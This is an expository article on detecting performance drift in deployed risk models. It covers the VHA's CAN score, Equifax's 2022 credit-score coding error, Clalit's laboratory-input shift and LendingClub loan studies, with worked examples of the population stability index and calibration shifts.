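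Whether this counts as a failure depends on how the VHA uses the score. If a programme has room for a tenth of patients, the top tenth are still the best people to offer it to, though fewer of them would have gone into hospital or died. If staff take a score of 90 to mean a particular level of risk, they will overestimate that risk. Recalibration, the usual repair, would correct the probabilities without changing who is flagged, because it keeps patients in the same order. The VHA could raise the positive predictive value by flagging fewer people, but it would then miss more of those who end up in hospital.

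### Healthier patients or fewer recorded admissions

Hutchins and colleagues provide some evidence that the base rate did not fall because veterans had become healthier. They compared patients in the top tenth for predicted one-year admission risk in 2018 and in 2020. The average predicted risk was nearly the same (33% and 32%), but the share with an acute hospital stay in the following year fell from 24.0% to 20.0%, while the share who died rose from 8.4% to 9.1%. The 2020 group's follow-up year overlapped with the pandemic, which could have both raised deaths and kept people out of hospital.

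The pandemic is a weaker explanation for the first and larger fall. The 90 days after the last score of December 2019 ended in late March 2020. VHA hospitals admitted 42% fewer patients between 11 March and 21 April than in the six weeks before, according to MDedge's *Non–COVID-19 VA Hospital Admissions Drop During the Pandemic*. A drop of that size over roughly the last 18 of the 90 days would lower the outcome rate by about 8%, but the rate fell by 20% from the year before. This rough calculation suggests that the pandemic caused less than half of the fall.

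Another possible cause is that veterans were going to other hospitals. The MISSION Act, which took effect in June 2019, made it easier for veterans to use community hospitals at the VHA's expense. Hahn, Naiditch and colleagues (2025), in *Intensive Care Unit Admissions Purchased or Delivered by Veterans*, found that community intensive care admissions grew by 47% between 2019 and 2023, while those in the VHA's own hospitals fell by 21%.

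It is unclear whether the study's outcome counts only stays in VHA hospitals. If it does, a veteran whom the model correctly flagged but who was admitted to a community hospital would appear as a false positive. Hutchins and colleagues describe the one-year score as predicting admission to a VHA hospital. But *Risk of Hospital Readmissions and Association With Receipt of Post‐Hospitalization Care Coordination* reports that the VHA's data warehouse also holds records of the outside care it pays for, so the researchers could have included those stays.

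The weekly scores could help separate the two explanations. Patients scored by 12 December 2019 had completed their 90 days by 11 March 2020, when the fall in admissions that MDedge describes began. If their outcome rate was already well below the previous year's, the fall in admissions can't be the main cause. Kolla and colleagues used only one score per patient per year, so their results can't be used for this comparison.

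### The search for causes among the inputs

Kolla and colleagues looked for causes mainly in the model's inputs. Between 2016 and 2020, 19 inputs shifted markedly, mostly in the last year. Patients had fewer office visits and hospital stays and more telehealth appointments, and their recorded blood pressure, pulse and laboratory results changed. The researchers then refitted the model on 2016 data, first without any of the suspect inputs and then without one type at a time, but none of these versions drifted less.

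The study's abstract nevertheless calls demographic, utilisation and laboratory variables significant contributors to drift. The evidence shows only that these variables changed during the same period. It is also unsurprising that removing inputs failed. At a base rate of 2.97%, a model that flags a tenth of patients needs a sensitivity of 61% to keep a positive predictive value of 18.2%. This model's sensitivity was 48%, and removing inputs was unlikely to raise it that far.

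Retraining on newer data has the same problem. Kolla and colleagues planned to compare their reduced models with a model retrained on 2018 and 2019 records, but they report no result for it in the main article. A retrained model might give better probabilities, but it could restore the old positive predictive value only by ranking patients far better than the original did.

The average predicted risk was 3.9% in both December 2018 and December 2019, so the inputs, as the formula weighs them, implied about the same risk. But fewer patients with a given score had the outcome in 2019. This pattern fits concept drift or a base-rate change much better than input drift, although the researchers acknowledge that they did not measure changes in how the inputs relate to the outcome.

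Two of the study's authors have helped develop a method that does. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, split a change in a model's average error into two parts:

change in average error = [E₁(Z₀) − E₀(Z₀)] + E₁(Z₁ − Z₀)

Z₀ and Z₁ are the expected errors for a patient with given inputs in the earlier and later periods. E₀ and E₁ are averages over the patients in each period. The bracket is the part due to input drift, and the last term is the part due to different outcomes among patients with the same inputs.

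The method then tests, for each part separately, whether any subgroup above a chosen size has become worse by more than a chosen amount. If one has, the method looks for a few variables that could explain the change. It keeps as candidates the variables that the data don't rule out. This is fairly weak evidence, so a human expert still has to check the list.

The split can point to different repairs. In *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024), a model of hospital readmission fell from 70% to 53% accuracy when researchers applied it only to heart failure patients, mainly because the inputs differed. A model of insurance coverage fell from 84% to 66% between two US states, mainly because people with the same inputs had different outcomes. For the CAN score, different outcomes for the same inputs would probably account for most of the decline in performance.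 Identifying the veterans most affected could help show whether they had stayed well, avoided care or gone to another hospital. But no analysis of the inputs can recover hospital stays missing from the outcome data.

### The effect on a measure of palliative care

Several VHA offices track the share of high-risk veterans who have a palliative care visit. Kolla and colleagues recalculated a version of this measure, defining high risk as a score of 90 or more. The last two rows below are calculated from their figures.

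| | 2018 scores | 2020 scores |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk patients with a palliative care visit | 2.89% | 2.76% |
| False positives among all high-risk patients | 81.6% | 85.7% |
| False positives among high-risk patients with a visit | 61.2% | 69.1% |
| True positives with a visit | 6.1% | 6.0% |
| False positives with a visit | 2.2% | 2.2% |

In *Ensuring Accuracy in Clinical AI*, an HMP Global Learning Network interview, the study's senior author Ravi Parikh warns that the measure looked stable while the underlying population changed, which could mislead policymakers about the quality of care. The article's summary goes further, describing the rise from 61% to 69% as a sign of misallocated resources.

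The last two rows don't support that stronger reading. Patients of each kind were about as likely to have a visit in 2020 as in 2018, but the group included more false positives. A false positive here only means that the patient neither went into hospital nor died within 90 days, and Parikh notes that palliative care can help people who are not close to death.

Parikh's concern about the measure still holds. To keep the measure at 2.89% in 2020, the VHA would have had to raise the visit rate among true positives from 6.0% to about 6.9%. An administrator comparing the two years could have mistaken a change in the base rate for slightly worse care. Parikh suggests pausing such measures when a disruption makes them invalid.

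### Why nobody on a ward or in a clinic would notice

Suppose a doctor has 1,000 patients and the software flags 100 of them. At the old rate, about 18 of the flagged patients go into hospital or die within 90 days, and at the new rate about 14 do. Chance alone moves the first number by about four in either direction in a typical year. To notice the change, the doctor would also have to follow all 100 patients, and one who stays well looks like a success for the clinic.

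A whole clinic would not find the change much easier to detect. The VHA provides primary care at more than 900 locations (Chang, Zulman and colleagues, 2020, *Use of General Primary Care, Specialized Primary Care, and Other Veterans Affairs*), so an average location would have about 6,000 patients and 600 flags. Roughly 110 of those flags would be correct at the old rate and 86 at the new rate, a difference that is still hard to tell from chance.

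In the national data, the base rate fell by 0.76 percentage points between the 2018 and 2019 scores, far more than the roughly 0.01 points expected from chance with 5.5 million patients. Outcomes were known after 90 days, whereas some loan outcomes take years. By April 2020, an analyst could have divided the observed rate by the average predicted risk and found that the ratio had dropped from 1.0 to 0.8. Kolla and colleagues began their analysis in January 2023 and published it in August 2025.

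Vanderbilt University Medical Center tracks model performance more often. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* describes a monthly comparison of observed and expected outcomes for a readmission model in live use there. The researchers warn that they may miss readmissions to other hospitals. If more patients went elsewhere, the ratio of observed to expected readmissions would fall even if the model were still right about who needed hospital care.

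## Changed inputs: Equifax credit scores in 2022 and a laboratory test at Clalit in 2023

In March 2022 a programming error at Equifax, one of the three large US credit bureaus, fed wrong values into models that calculate credit scores. The borrowers' finances and the scoring formulas had not changed. Equifax began investigating after five days and fully fixed the error after 22, long before a loan made on a wrong score could count as a default. Outcome tracking, which revealed the decline in the VHA's risk score, would have been far too slow, so the error could be detected in that time only by checking the inputs or the scores.

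### A date that stopped moving

Equifax calculated the scores on a system called the Online Model Server. Software on the server turns a credit file into attributes, summary values such as the age of the oldest account, and a scoring model combines them. CFPB's *Consent Order* (2025) traces the error to a code change on 17 March 2022, after which the server calculated some date-based attributes from a fixed date instead of the current one. One of these was whether a consumer had ever been 60 days late on a credit card. The CFPB found that Equifax had put "test code" into live use.

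National Mortgage Professional's *Equifax Telling Lenders Of Potential Errors In Credit Scores* (2022) cites an anonymous source in the credit resale trade who named two more attributes: the age of the oldest account and the number of credit inquiries within one month.

Suppose the fixed date was 17 March and a lender requested a score on 6 April. The count of recent inquiries should cover the month up to 6 April, but the server would count those from mid-February to 17 March. If a borrower had applied for four credit cards on 20 February, the server would still count those applications as recent, and the score would be too low. If the software ignored anything after its fixed date, it would miss four applications made on 25 March, and the score would be too high.

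Equifax (2022) stressed that the information in consumers' credit reports had not changed, which meant that borrowers who checked them would have found nothing wrong. Equifax sold some of the faulty attributes directly, so lenders and other companies that used them in their own models could also get wrong results.

### How far the scores moved

The published counts differ mainly because they cover different people. Fannie Mae, which buys mortgages from lenders, reported Equifax's estimate for all scores in its notice *Equifax Coding Error* (2022). The figures for individual lenders come from a Wall Street Journal article quoted in a *Class Action Complaint* (2022) by Nydia Jenkins, a Florida borrower.

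| Group | Size of the error | Source |
|---|---|---|
| All scores based on Equifax data in the period | About 12% possibly affected | Fannie Mae |
| Mortgage scores from the server | About 88% unaffected, under 9% moved by up to 10 points, under 3% by 11 to 20, under 1% by more than 20 | National Mortgage Professional |
| Consumers seeking credit | Fewer than 300,000 moved by 25 points or more | Equifax |
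| Consumers with scores that were too low | Over 600,000 by 10 points or more, 139,000 by 25 or more | CFPB |
| Applicants at one big bank | 18% had wrong scores, with an average swing of 8 points | *Class Action Complaint* |
| Applicants at one large car lender | About 10% had wrong scores, several thousand by 25 points or more | *Class Action Complaint* |

Equifax's figure of 300,000 and the CFPB's figure of 139,000 are compatible if Equifax counted score changes in both directions. If so, up to about 160,000 people had scores at least 25 points too high. Those errors mostly hurt lenders, who would have underestimated their risk.

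The plaintiffs' lawyers say in Gibbs Mura's *Landmark $100 Million Settlement Reached in Equifax Credit Score Misreporting Class Action* (2026) that about 4 million people had their scores lowered. But the *Class Settlement Agreement and Release* (2026) covers everyone for whom Equifax reported a wrong score or attribute, in either direction. The number of people with lowered scores must therefore be smaller, unless every error lowered a score.

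The number of lending decisions that changed is less certain. According to Fortune (2022), Equifax initially estimated that only a small number of people whose scores changed may have received a different decision. The CFPB later wrote that thousands may have been offered worse terms. The number depends on how lenders use the scores. If a lender's price tiers are 20 points wide and applicants are spread evenly within them, a 10-point drop puts half of them in a worse tier. A lender with a single cut-off would change far fewer decisions.

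If the allegations are correct, Jenkins's case shows how much an individual could lose. In January she was pre-approved for a car loan at about $350 a month. In early April a dealer refused the loan, citing a score that she says was wrong by 130 points. She then took a loan elsewhere at $252 every two weeks, or about $546 a month. Equifax denies wrongdoing.

### Who noticed, and when others found out

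The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Assurance of Voluntary Compliance* (2024) states that Equifax began investigating on 22 March. It also explains why accounts disagree about when the error ended, since Equifax fixed it partially on 6 April and fully on 8 April. It isn't clear who noticed the error first. Equifax wrote that it "identified" the problem, which could mean an automatic alarm, an engineer's observation or a customer's complaint.

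| Date in 2022 | Event | Days since the error began |
|---|---|---|
| 17 March | Equifax changes the code | 0 |
| 22 March | Equifax starts to investigate | 5 |
| 6 April | Partial fix | 20 |
| 8 April | Full fix | 22 |
| 19 May | A company that resells credit data posts a notice for its customers | 63 |
| 27 May | The mortgage trade press reports the error | 71 |
| 1 and 2 June | Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac notify lenders | 76 and 77 |
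| 2 August | Equifax issues a public statement as the Wall Street Journal reports on the error | 138 |

The notice of 19 May is SharperLending's *Equifax OMS Issue Remediated* (2022). Its date is consistent with what National Mortgage Professional's source said, that lenders first heard about the error around 20 May. In June, Equifax's chief executive told investors that the company had been working with customers for five or six weeks, so some customers may have known by late April. Freddie Mac (2022), which also buys mortgages, wrote on 2 June that it had been notified only recently. If most lenders learned of the error around 19 May, that was 41 days after the full fix, nearly twice as long as the error had lasted.

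Borrowers waited longer to be told, and in May the company was not notifying them, according to the same trade source. Some may have heard from their lender, because Equifax offered to reimburse lenders and insurers that corrected a customer's terms. National Mortgage News' *Equifax settles complaint of coding error impacting scores* reports that dozens did so. In 2026, more than four years after the error, people covered by the class settlement received individual notices by email or post. They have until 28 December 2026 to claim a share of the $100 million, and the court will consider final approval in January 2027, according to Fox 5 DC's *Deadline nears to claim payment from Equifax's $100M credit score settlement* (2026).

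### What lenders could have seen

To a loan officer looking at one applicant's score, a score that is 15 points too low looks ordinary. The Wall Street Journal's source described a small number of more noticeable errors, in which applicants went from no score to one in the 700s, or the reverse.

A lender's statistics would not have helped much either. At the big bank in the table, 18% of applicants had wrong scores, which were off by an average of 8 points. Even if every error had been downward, the bank's average score would have fallen by only about 1.4 points. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 100 points, the averages of two groups of 10,000 applicants typically differ by that much by chance.

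Equifax was much better placed to find the error, because it could run the same credit file through the old and new code. The settlement agreement says the company compared the affected scores with simulated corrected ones in 2022. The same comparison before release would probably have exposed the fault, as long as the test covered several days, because code with its date fixed at 17 March still gives the right answer on that day.

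The remedies in Pennsylvania's settlement follow this logic. Equifax must review and test any code change that could lower scores before putting it into use, and train its developers to keep test systems separate from live ones. The settlement includes much less about monitoring inputs once the code is live. Equifax says its move to a new cloud system will add controls and monitoring to help detect similar problems.

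The CFPB found that a second Equifax error from March 2022 had duplicated disputed debt collection entries in 46,400 consumers' files. The company corrected the code on 12 April but did not finish removing the duplicates until at least November. While doing so, it found another 10,000 duplicates, created since January 2020. The second error was harder to find by looking at averages because Equifax holds data on most American adults, so 46,400 faulty files would hardly change the national distribution of any attribute. A simple rule that searches each file for identical entries would be a better check.

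### The population stability index

To calculate the population stability index (PSI), an analyst divides an input or score into bands and records the share of cases in each band during a reference period. If p is a band's reference share and q its new share, the index is:

PSI = Σ (q − p) × ln(q / p)

The sum runs over all bands, and ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose a lender divides its past applicants into four bands of 25% each, and later applicants fall into those bands at 15%, 20%, 30% and 35%.

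| Band | Reference share | New share | q − p | ln(q / p) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 15% | −0.10 | −0.511 | 0.051 |
| 2 | 25% | 20% | −0.05 | −0.223 | 0.011 |
| 3 | 25% | 30% | 0.05 | 0.182 | 0.009 |
| 4 | 25% | 35% | 0.10 | 0.336 | 0.034 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0 | | 0.105 |

A band that shrinks has a negative difference and a negative logarithm, so it adds to the index, just as a band that grows does. The index is zero only if every share stays the same. It doesn't change when cases move within a band, and it becomes infinite if a band that once had cases is now empty. Analysts usually merge small bands to avoid infinite values.

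By convention, a value below 0.1 means little change, 0.1 to 0.25 means a moderate change worth checking, and anything higher means a major change. The example falls just inside the middle range. Credit analysts usually trace these cut-offs to Edward Lewis's 1994 handbook *An Introduction to Credit Scoring*. They are rules of thumb from lending practice and are not adjusted for the number of cases.

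The number of cases matters a great deal. Bilal Yurdakul worked out the index's behaviour in a 2018 dissertation, *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*. If nothing has really changed, the index for B bands, with n reference cases and m new ones, behaves approximately like this:

PSI ≈ (1/n + 1/m) × a chi-square variable with B − 1 degrees of freedom

With four bands, if nothing has changed, the chi-square variable exceeds 7.81 only 5% of the time. For 100 cases in each period, 7.81 corresponds to an index of 0.156, so the example's 0.105 could easily be due to chance. For 1,000 cases in each period, the limit is 0.016, and 0.105 would be overwhelming evidence of a change.

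The usual cut-off of 0.1 can therefore miss real changes or raise false alarms. With 100 cases in each period and no real change, the index would exceed 0.1 in about 17% of comparisons using four bands and in roughly 80% using ten. A small hospital that copied a bank's settings would get frequent false alarms.

For a company the size of Equifax, the opposite problem is more likely. If scores fell into four equal bands and the error pushed 12% of the people in each of the upper three down by one band, the shares would become 28%, 25%, 25% and 22% from the lowest band to the highest, and the index would be about 0.007. That is far below 0.1, so the customary rule would have raised no alarm. The actual error was milder than this example, since most of the affected scores moved by 10 points or less. With 100,000 cases in each period, a significance test would have signalled a change at any index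 above 0.00016. But a test that sensitive would also react to every holiday season and marketing campaign, and an analyst would still have to work out which changes mattered.

Checking each attribute separately would have given Equifax a better chance of detecting the error, because only the date-based attributes were wrong. A shift in the number of recent inquiries is easier to see before the model combines that number with dozens of correct values.

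### The laboratory value at Clalit

Clalit Health Services, Israel's largest health care provider, monitors the inputs to its risk models. In mid-2023 this monitoring flagged a shift in values for lactate dehydrogenase, an enzyme that damaged cells release into the blood. Such values can shift without any change in the patients, for example when a laboratory buys a new analyser or reports results in different units.

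A simulation estimated that after 18 months, the shift would have changed the risk scores of nearly 10% of patients by more than 0.1%, and those of about 1% by more than 1%. If these changes are in percentage points of risk, a patient at 9.5% could cross a threshold of 10%, but most patients would have received the same care.

No doctor would notice a risk that was wrong by a tenth of a point. The problem would also have been hard to detect from outcome records, because an error of one or two points in 1% of patients barely affects a model's overall calibration. Input monitoring was probably the only method that could have found it early.

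The simulated changes were small, however, and the case doesn't show how much work it took to find them. Clalit's staff may have investigated few or many other alarms that year, and that number matters as much as the one success to a hospital deciding whether such monitoring is worth the effort. The simulation measured how far scores moved, as Equifax's analysis did, but not how many patients were harmed. An organisation can recalculate scores in this way only if it keeps the inputs its model received, and *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for such records.

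### A test for harmful shifts in Toronto

In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment of Clinical AI Models* (2025), Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues tried to detect data shifts that worsen a model's predictions, without waiting for patients' outcomes. They monitored a model that predicted death in hospital, using records from 2010 to 2020 of about 143,000 patients on the general medicine wards of seven Toronto hospitals.

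Their method runs a reference group of patients and a newer group through the trained model, then uses a statistical test to estimate whether the two sets of outputs could plausibly have come from the same distribution. Changes in an input that the model ignores don't set off an alarm, which removes one source of false alarms in the PSI.

The changes that triggered the test included differences in patients' demographics, laboratory tests, type of hospital and where patients came from, such as nursing homes or other acute hospitals. Some shifts were harmful in only one direction. They were harmful when models trained at community hospitals were used at academic hospitals, but models trained at academic hospitals transferred well to community ones. The PSI could not have shown this difference, because swapping the reference and new shares in its formula gives the same number.

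The researchers then tested two repairs. Adapting a model to each type of hospital worked better than using one model trained on all of them. During the first months of the pandemic, updating the model whenever the test detected a shift worked better than leaving it unchanged, so the alarms were at least useful for timing updates. But retraining requires outcome labels even if detection doesn't, so a lender that receives the same alarm may have to wait a year for the labels it needs.

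### Alarms about changes that do no harm

The main weakness of input monitoring is that most changes in inputs are harmless. Chance also causes false alarms. A hospital that tests 100 independent inputs every week at the usual 5% level should expect about five a week even if nothing changes. Staff who keep investigating false alarms are likely to develop alert fatigue.

One response is to weight each input's PSI by the input's importance to the model. Suppose one input has a PSI of 0.30 and accounts for 1% of total importance, while another has a PSI of 0.08 and accounts for 40%. The customary cut-offs would flag only the first. The weighted values are 0.003 for the first and 0.032 for the second, so the second now ranks higher, which is more sensible.

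For a logistic regression, an analyst can calculate the effect directly by multiplying the change in an input's average by that input's coefficient. In the earlier invented sepsis formula, the coefficient for lactate was 0.5. If the average lactate level rose by 0.5, the average log-odds would rise by 0.25, which would multiply a typical patient's odds by about 1.28. An input with a coefficient of 0.01 would have to rise by 25 units to have the same effect.

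Weighting inputs by their average importance should reduce pointless alarms, but the average can hide an input that matters little for most patients and decides the score of a few. In the Clalit simulation, the score changed noticeably for only about one patient in a hundred. It is safer to recalculate individual scores with and without the suspected change and count how many cross a decision threshold. This is practical only when the analyst knows what the correct input would have been, as Equifax did once it had found the fixed date.

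Even a large shift in an important input may not be an error. The Toronto test has the same difficulty, because a shift in the model's outputs can be the right response to sicker patients. No weighting will reveal concept drift that leaves the inputs unchanged.

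## Loan outcomes that arrive years late: tests on LendingClub data

Concept drift that leaves the inputs unchanged shows only in outcomes. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) puts the delay before outcomes are known at 12 to 36 months for consumer credit, compared with 30 to 180 days for payment fraud. Two studies from 2026 used public records from LendingClub, an American online lender, to test what can be detected. One ran monitors that need no outcomes, and the other compared loans from 2013 and 2016 after their outcomes were known.

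### Why bad loans are known before good ones

A borrower can default in the first few months, but the lender can't be sure a three-year loan is good until the borrower has repaid all of it. Many lenders shorten the wait by counting only defaults within 12 months. Amed, Chan and Banerjee (2025) point out in *PDx* that even then, the newest loans in the training data are a year old when the model goes live. They add that lenders typically leave a model unchanged for nearly another year, so by the end it reflects borrowers from about two years earlier.

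Bad loans reach a final status sooner than good ones, so a dataset that keeps only finished loans overstates the default rate of recent loans. Suppose a lender makes 1,000 loans and 150 of them default, all within 18 months. By then, half of the other 850 borrowers have repaid early and half are still paying. Of the 575 finished loans, 150 are defaults, a rate of 26%, although the true rate is 15%.

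In the LendingClub data that Shoeibi and colleagues used, the default rate rose from 15.6% for 2013 loans to 23.3% for 2016 loans. The data leave out unfinished loans, and the researchers could not tell how much of the rise came from this omission because the data don't give the length of each loan or the date of the last update.

### Applicants whose outcomes never arrive

A lender never learns whether an applicant it declined would have repaid. *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026) credits Lakkaraju and colleagues with formalising this "selective labels problem" in 2017. The lender finds out when its model approves someone who then defaults, but not when the model refuses someone who would have repaid. If a group of borrowers became much safer and the model refused all of them, the lender would have no loan outcomes showing that the model was wrong.

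This gap can include most applicants. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (Bücker, 2026) reports that LendingClub funded 223,102 of its 1,839,397 applications in 2014, or 12%.

Reject inference means estimating how declined applicants would have repaid. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) describes several versions. In a simple one, the lender trains a model on accepted applicants, uses it to label declined applicants as good or bad, and retrains on both groups. In another, called parcelling, the lender sorts declined applicants into score bands and assumes a default rate for each band, usually higher than the rate among accepted applicants. The new labels come either from the old model or from an assumption, so they are poor evidence of whether the old model was wrong about declined applicants.

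Kozodoi and colleagues could test such methods properly because their data included small loans that a lender had approved at random. They found that reject inference improved the models only modestly, and that testing on accepted applicants alone gave misleading results. Correcting the test for the missing applicants was more useful. Their results suggest that a lender could raise its profit by about 8% if it used the corrected test to decide what share of applicants to accept. Random approvals cost money, because some of those borrowers will default, but they provide real outcomes for people the lender would normally decline.

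Leaving out declined applicants can also change which model looks best. In *Hidden Tails*, Mansouri (2026) compared three models on 390,644 LendingClub applications from 2012, of which 53,367 had become loans with known outcomes. Mansouri scored the models by the average squared error among the worst 5% of predictions, so lower is better. On accepted loans alone, a logistic regression that gave extra weight to defaults did best, with 0.661. When Mansouri included estimates for declined applicants, that model came last with 0.813, behind ordinary logistic regression (0.805) and a model made of many small decision trees (0.733).

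Those estimates assume that declined applicants would default as often as accepted ones with the same recorded details. This is a big assumption for the 180,903 applicants with credit scores below 660, because none of them received a loan. The measure is also a questionable guide to usefulness, since a model that predicted a 50% risk for everyone would score 0.25 and beat all three.

Statisticians can sometimes correct for missing outcomes if they have a characteristic that predicts repayment but played no part in the decision to lend. Bücker explains that a lender's own records are unlikely to contain one, because a scorecard built to predict default includes whatever helps predict it, and anything left out is probably of little help in predicting repayment.

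A 2013 analysis of 9,780 applications to a German bank, co-written by Bücker, used the number of months at the current address for this purpose. On re-examination, that characteristic was almost unrelated to repayment, with a test statistic of 0.33 against a usual minimum of 10. None of the six LendingClub characteristics that Bücker checked was suitable either.

### Four monitors that need no outcomes

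In the test of label-free monitoring, published in April 2026, Solozobov trained a logistic regression on LendingClub loans from 2008. The model then scored each year's loans from 2009 to 2018 without any updates. The data covered 1,370,742 loans. Solozobov used four monitors:

- the population stability index (PSI) of the scores, with an alarm above 0.25
- the PSI of inputs such as income and credit score, with an alarm above 0.25
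- the entropy of the predictions, which is highest when the model gives a 50% risk, with an alarm above 0.5
- the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the model's confidence in 2008 and in the later year, with an alarm above 0.15

The table shows some of the results on the original data.

| Year of loans | Default rate | Score PSI | Input PSI | Alarms, out of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
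| 2009 | 13% | 0.014 | 0.506 | 2 |
| 2011 | 15% | 0.243 | 1.402 | 3 |
| 2013 | 16% | 1.029 | 1.890 | 4 |
| 2016 | 24% | 0.697 | 1.388 | 4 |
| 2018 | 25% | 0.759 | 1.958 | 4 |

All four alarms were on from 2012 onwards, so they could not signal anything new. Solozobov describes the design as a stress test, and a lender that replaced its model every year or two would see smaller shifts. The entropy alarm also seems badly set. If entropy is on the usual scale from 0 to 1, a model that correctly gave every borrower a 13% risk would have an entropy of 0.56 and set off the alarm.

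The size of the shift was a poor guide to the default rate. The score PSI peaked in 2013, when 16% of loans defaulted, and was a third lower in 2016, when 24% did. The later default rates may be too high, because the dataset seems to leave out unfinished loans. It has almost exactly as many 2013 loans as the dataset Shoeibi and colleagues used, which leaves them out.

Solozobov then altered the data in three ways, by amounts that grew over the years:

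- Changed inputs: random noise in income, the ratio of debt to income, and the share of available credit in use.
- Mixed drift: the same noise, plus reversed outcomes for up to 20% of loans, so that some defaults became good loans and the other way round.
- Pure concept drift: reversed outcomes for up to 25% of loans, with no change in the inputs.

| 2013 loans | Score PSI | Input PSI | Entropy | Confidence gap |
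|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 1.029 | 1.890 | 0.765 | 0.406 |
| Changed inputs | 1.211 | 1.944 | 0.736 | 0.380 |
| Mixed drift | 1.211 | 1.944 | 0.736 | 0.380 |
| Pure concept drift | 1.029 | 1.890 | 0.765 | 0.406 |

The noise raised the input PSI by up to 1.84 and the score PSI by up to 0.92. Its effect on the monitors was much weaker in 2013, when the noise was strongest but the inputs had already moved far from those of 2008. Entropy and the confidence gap even fell slightly that year, towards their normal range. A real lender would have no undamaged copy of the data for comparison, so it could easily have missed the noise in 2013.

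Pure concept drift had no effect on any monitor in any year, because Solozobov altered only the outcome labels and the monitors use only the inputs and the model's outputs. Solozobov therefore treats the result as a check that no outcome labels had leaked into the monitors. If the label reversals fell at random across all loans, they would have raised the 2013 default rate from 16% to 33% without changing any monitor's reading.

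If P(x) stays the same, any statistic calculated from x has the same distribution as before, whatever happens to P(y|x). This limit is logical, so neither a better monitor nor more data could get around it.

In practice, concept drift often comes with some change in the inputs, as it did in the pandemic, and a monitor could detect that change. But the readings for changed inputs alone and for mixed drift were identical, so a lender could not tell from them whether the relationship between inputs and defaults had also changed.

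### An audit with the outcomes known

In their September 2026 audit, Shoeibi and colleagues used loan outcomes, so they could look for concept drift directly. The audit had five layers, and they fixed the thresholds for each before seeing the results.

| Layer | What the researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Models trained on 2013 loans, tested on other 2013 loans and on 2016 loans | AUROC 0.007 to 0.017 higher on the 2016 loans |
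| Gap to a newer model | The 2013 models and models trained on 2016 loans, tested on the same 2016 loans | The newer models' AUROC was 0.008 to 0.016 higher |
| Calibration | Predicted and observed default rates, before and after adding one constant to the log-odds | Average error fell from 7–8 percentage points to 0.5–3 |
| Single inputs | How well each input alone separates defaults from good loans in each year | Numerical inputs changed about 2.5 times as much as in random splits of the data |
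| Artificial drift | The gap to a newer model after deliberate changes to the 2016 outcomes | Clear only for the largest changes |

The gap between the old model and a newer one is the most informative result about concept drift. If the relationship between the inputs and loan outcomes had changed a lot by 2016, a model trained on 2016 loans should rank that year's borrowers much better than the old model. It ranked them only slightly better, and its larger training set (234,445 loans against 134,804) may explain part of that gain. The results fit a change in the overall level of risk better than a large change in which borrowers are risky. A single constant can mostly correct a change in the overall level.

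Smaller changes could have gone unnoticed. In the last layer, the researchers used a rule based on debt and credit score to change 1.5%, 4.6% or 9.2% of the 2016 outcomes. A change counted as detected if it made the gap to a newer model at least 0.05 larger than the real gap. On average, only the 9.2% change met this threshold, widening the gap by 0.055. The 4.6% change, which would correspond to about 13,500 of the 293,057 loans from 2016, widened it by only 0.021.

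Detection of the 9.2% change also depended on the type of model. It was clear for random forests, which average many decision trees, but not for the other two types. Averaged equally across the three types, the increase was 0.048, just below the threshold. The audit is therefore decent evidence against a very large change in how the inputs relate to default, but weak evidence against a moderate one.

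### What the shift does to loan prices

The difference between the two default rates in log-odds is:

ln(0.233 / 0.767) − ln(0.156 / 0.844) ≈ −1.19 + 1.69 = 0.50

Adding this to a borrower's log-odds multiplies the odds of default by about 1.64. For a borrower with a predicted risk of 10%, the odds rise from 0.111 (1 to 9) to 0.182, which raises the risk to about 15%.

Suppose a lender makes one-year loans, and a borrower who defaults pays no interest and costs the lender 60% of the loan. Ignoring other costs, the lender breaks even at an interest rate of 0.6 × p / (1 − p), where p is the probability of default.

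| Predicted risk | Risk after the shift | Break-even rate before | Break-even rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8% | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| 10% | 15% | 6.7% | 10.9% |
| 20% | 29% | 15.0% | 24.6% |
| 30% | 41% | 25.7% | 42.2% |

If the lender charges 9% to borrowers with a predicted risk of 10%, it expects to earn $210 on each $10,000 loan. After the shift, it loses about $160 per loan.

A lender that monitors only the AUROC would miss this shift, because it leaves all borrowers ranked in the same order even though every loan is priced too low for its risk.

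The Brier score, the average squared difference between predicted probability and outcome, got worse by 0.047 to 0.049 in the audit. This change is hard to interpret because the score depends on the overall default rate. A forecaster who gave every borrower the correct average risk for the year would have scored 0.132 in 2013 and 0.179 in 2016, also a rise of 0.047. Comparing the average predicted risk with the observed default rate is a more direct check.

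An intercept shift corrects the probabilities with a single constant. To apply it in time, a lender has to estimate the new default rate before most outcomes are known.

### Early missed payments and loan cohorts

Missed payments are the earliest evidence of a loan's outcome. One of the datasets Amed and colleagues used comes from an Indian motorcycle and scooter lender. It counts a loan as bad if the borrower falls 30 days behind within three months, so this label is available nine months sooner than the 12-month one.

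A lender could use such a label to shift the model's intercept provisionally. Suppose 2.0% of past borrowers were 30 days behind after three months, compared with 3.2% of new borrowers, and the mix of predicted risks hasn't changed. The odds have risen by a factor of 1.62, which suggests adding 0.48 to the log-odds. With 10,000 new loans, the lender would see 320 late borrowers instead of 200, far more than chance would explain, but with 500 loans it would see 16 instead of 10, which could easily be chance.

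This assumes that early missed payments and eventual defaults move together. They may not if the lender offers payment holidays, which keep struggling borrowers from being recorded as late. Fraud can also raise the number of very early defaults without affecting other borrowers.

Lenders can also compare cohorts of loans at the same age, such as 2013 and 2016 loans 12 months after each was made. The CFPB's comparison of credit cards opened in 2016 and 2021 works this way. The calculation should divide defaults by all loans made, including those still being repaid. In the earlier example of 1,000 loans, this gives the correct 15% after 18 months rather than 26%.

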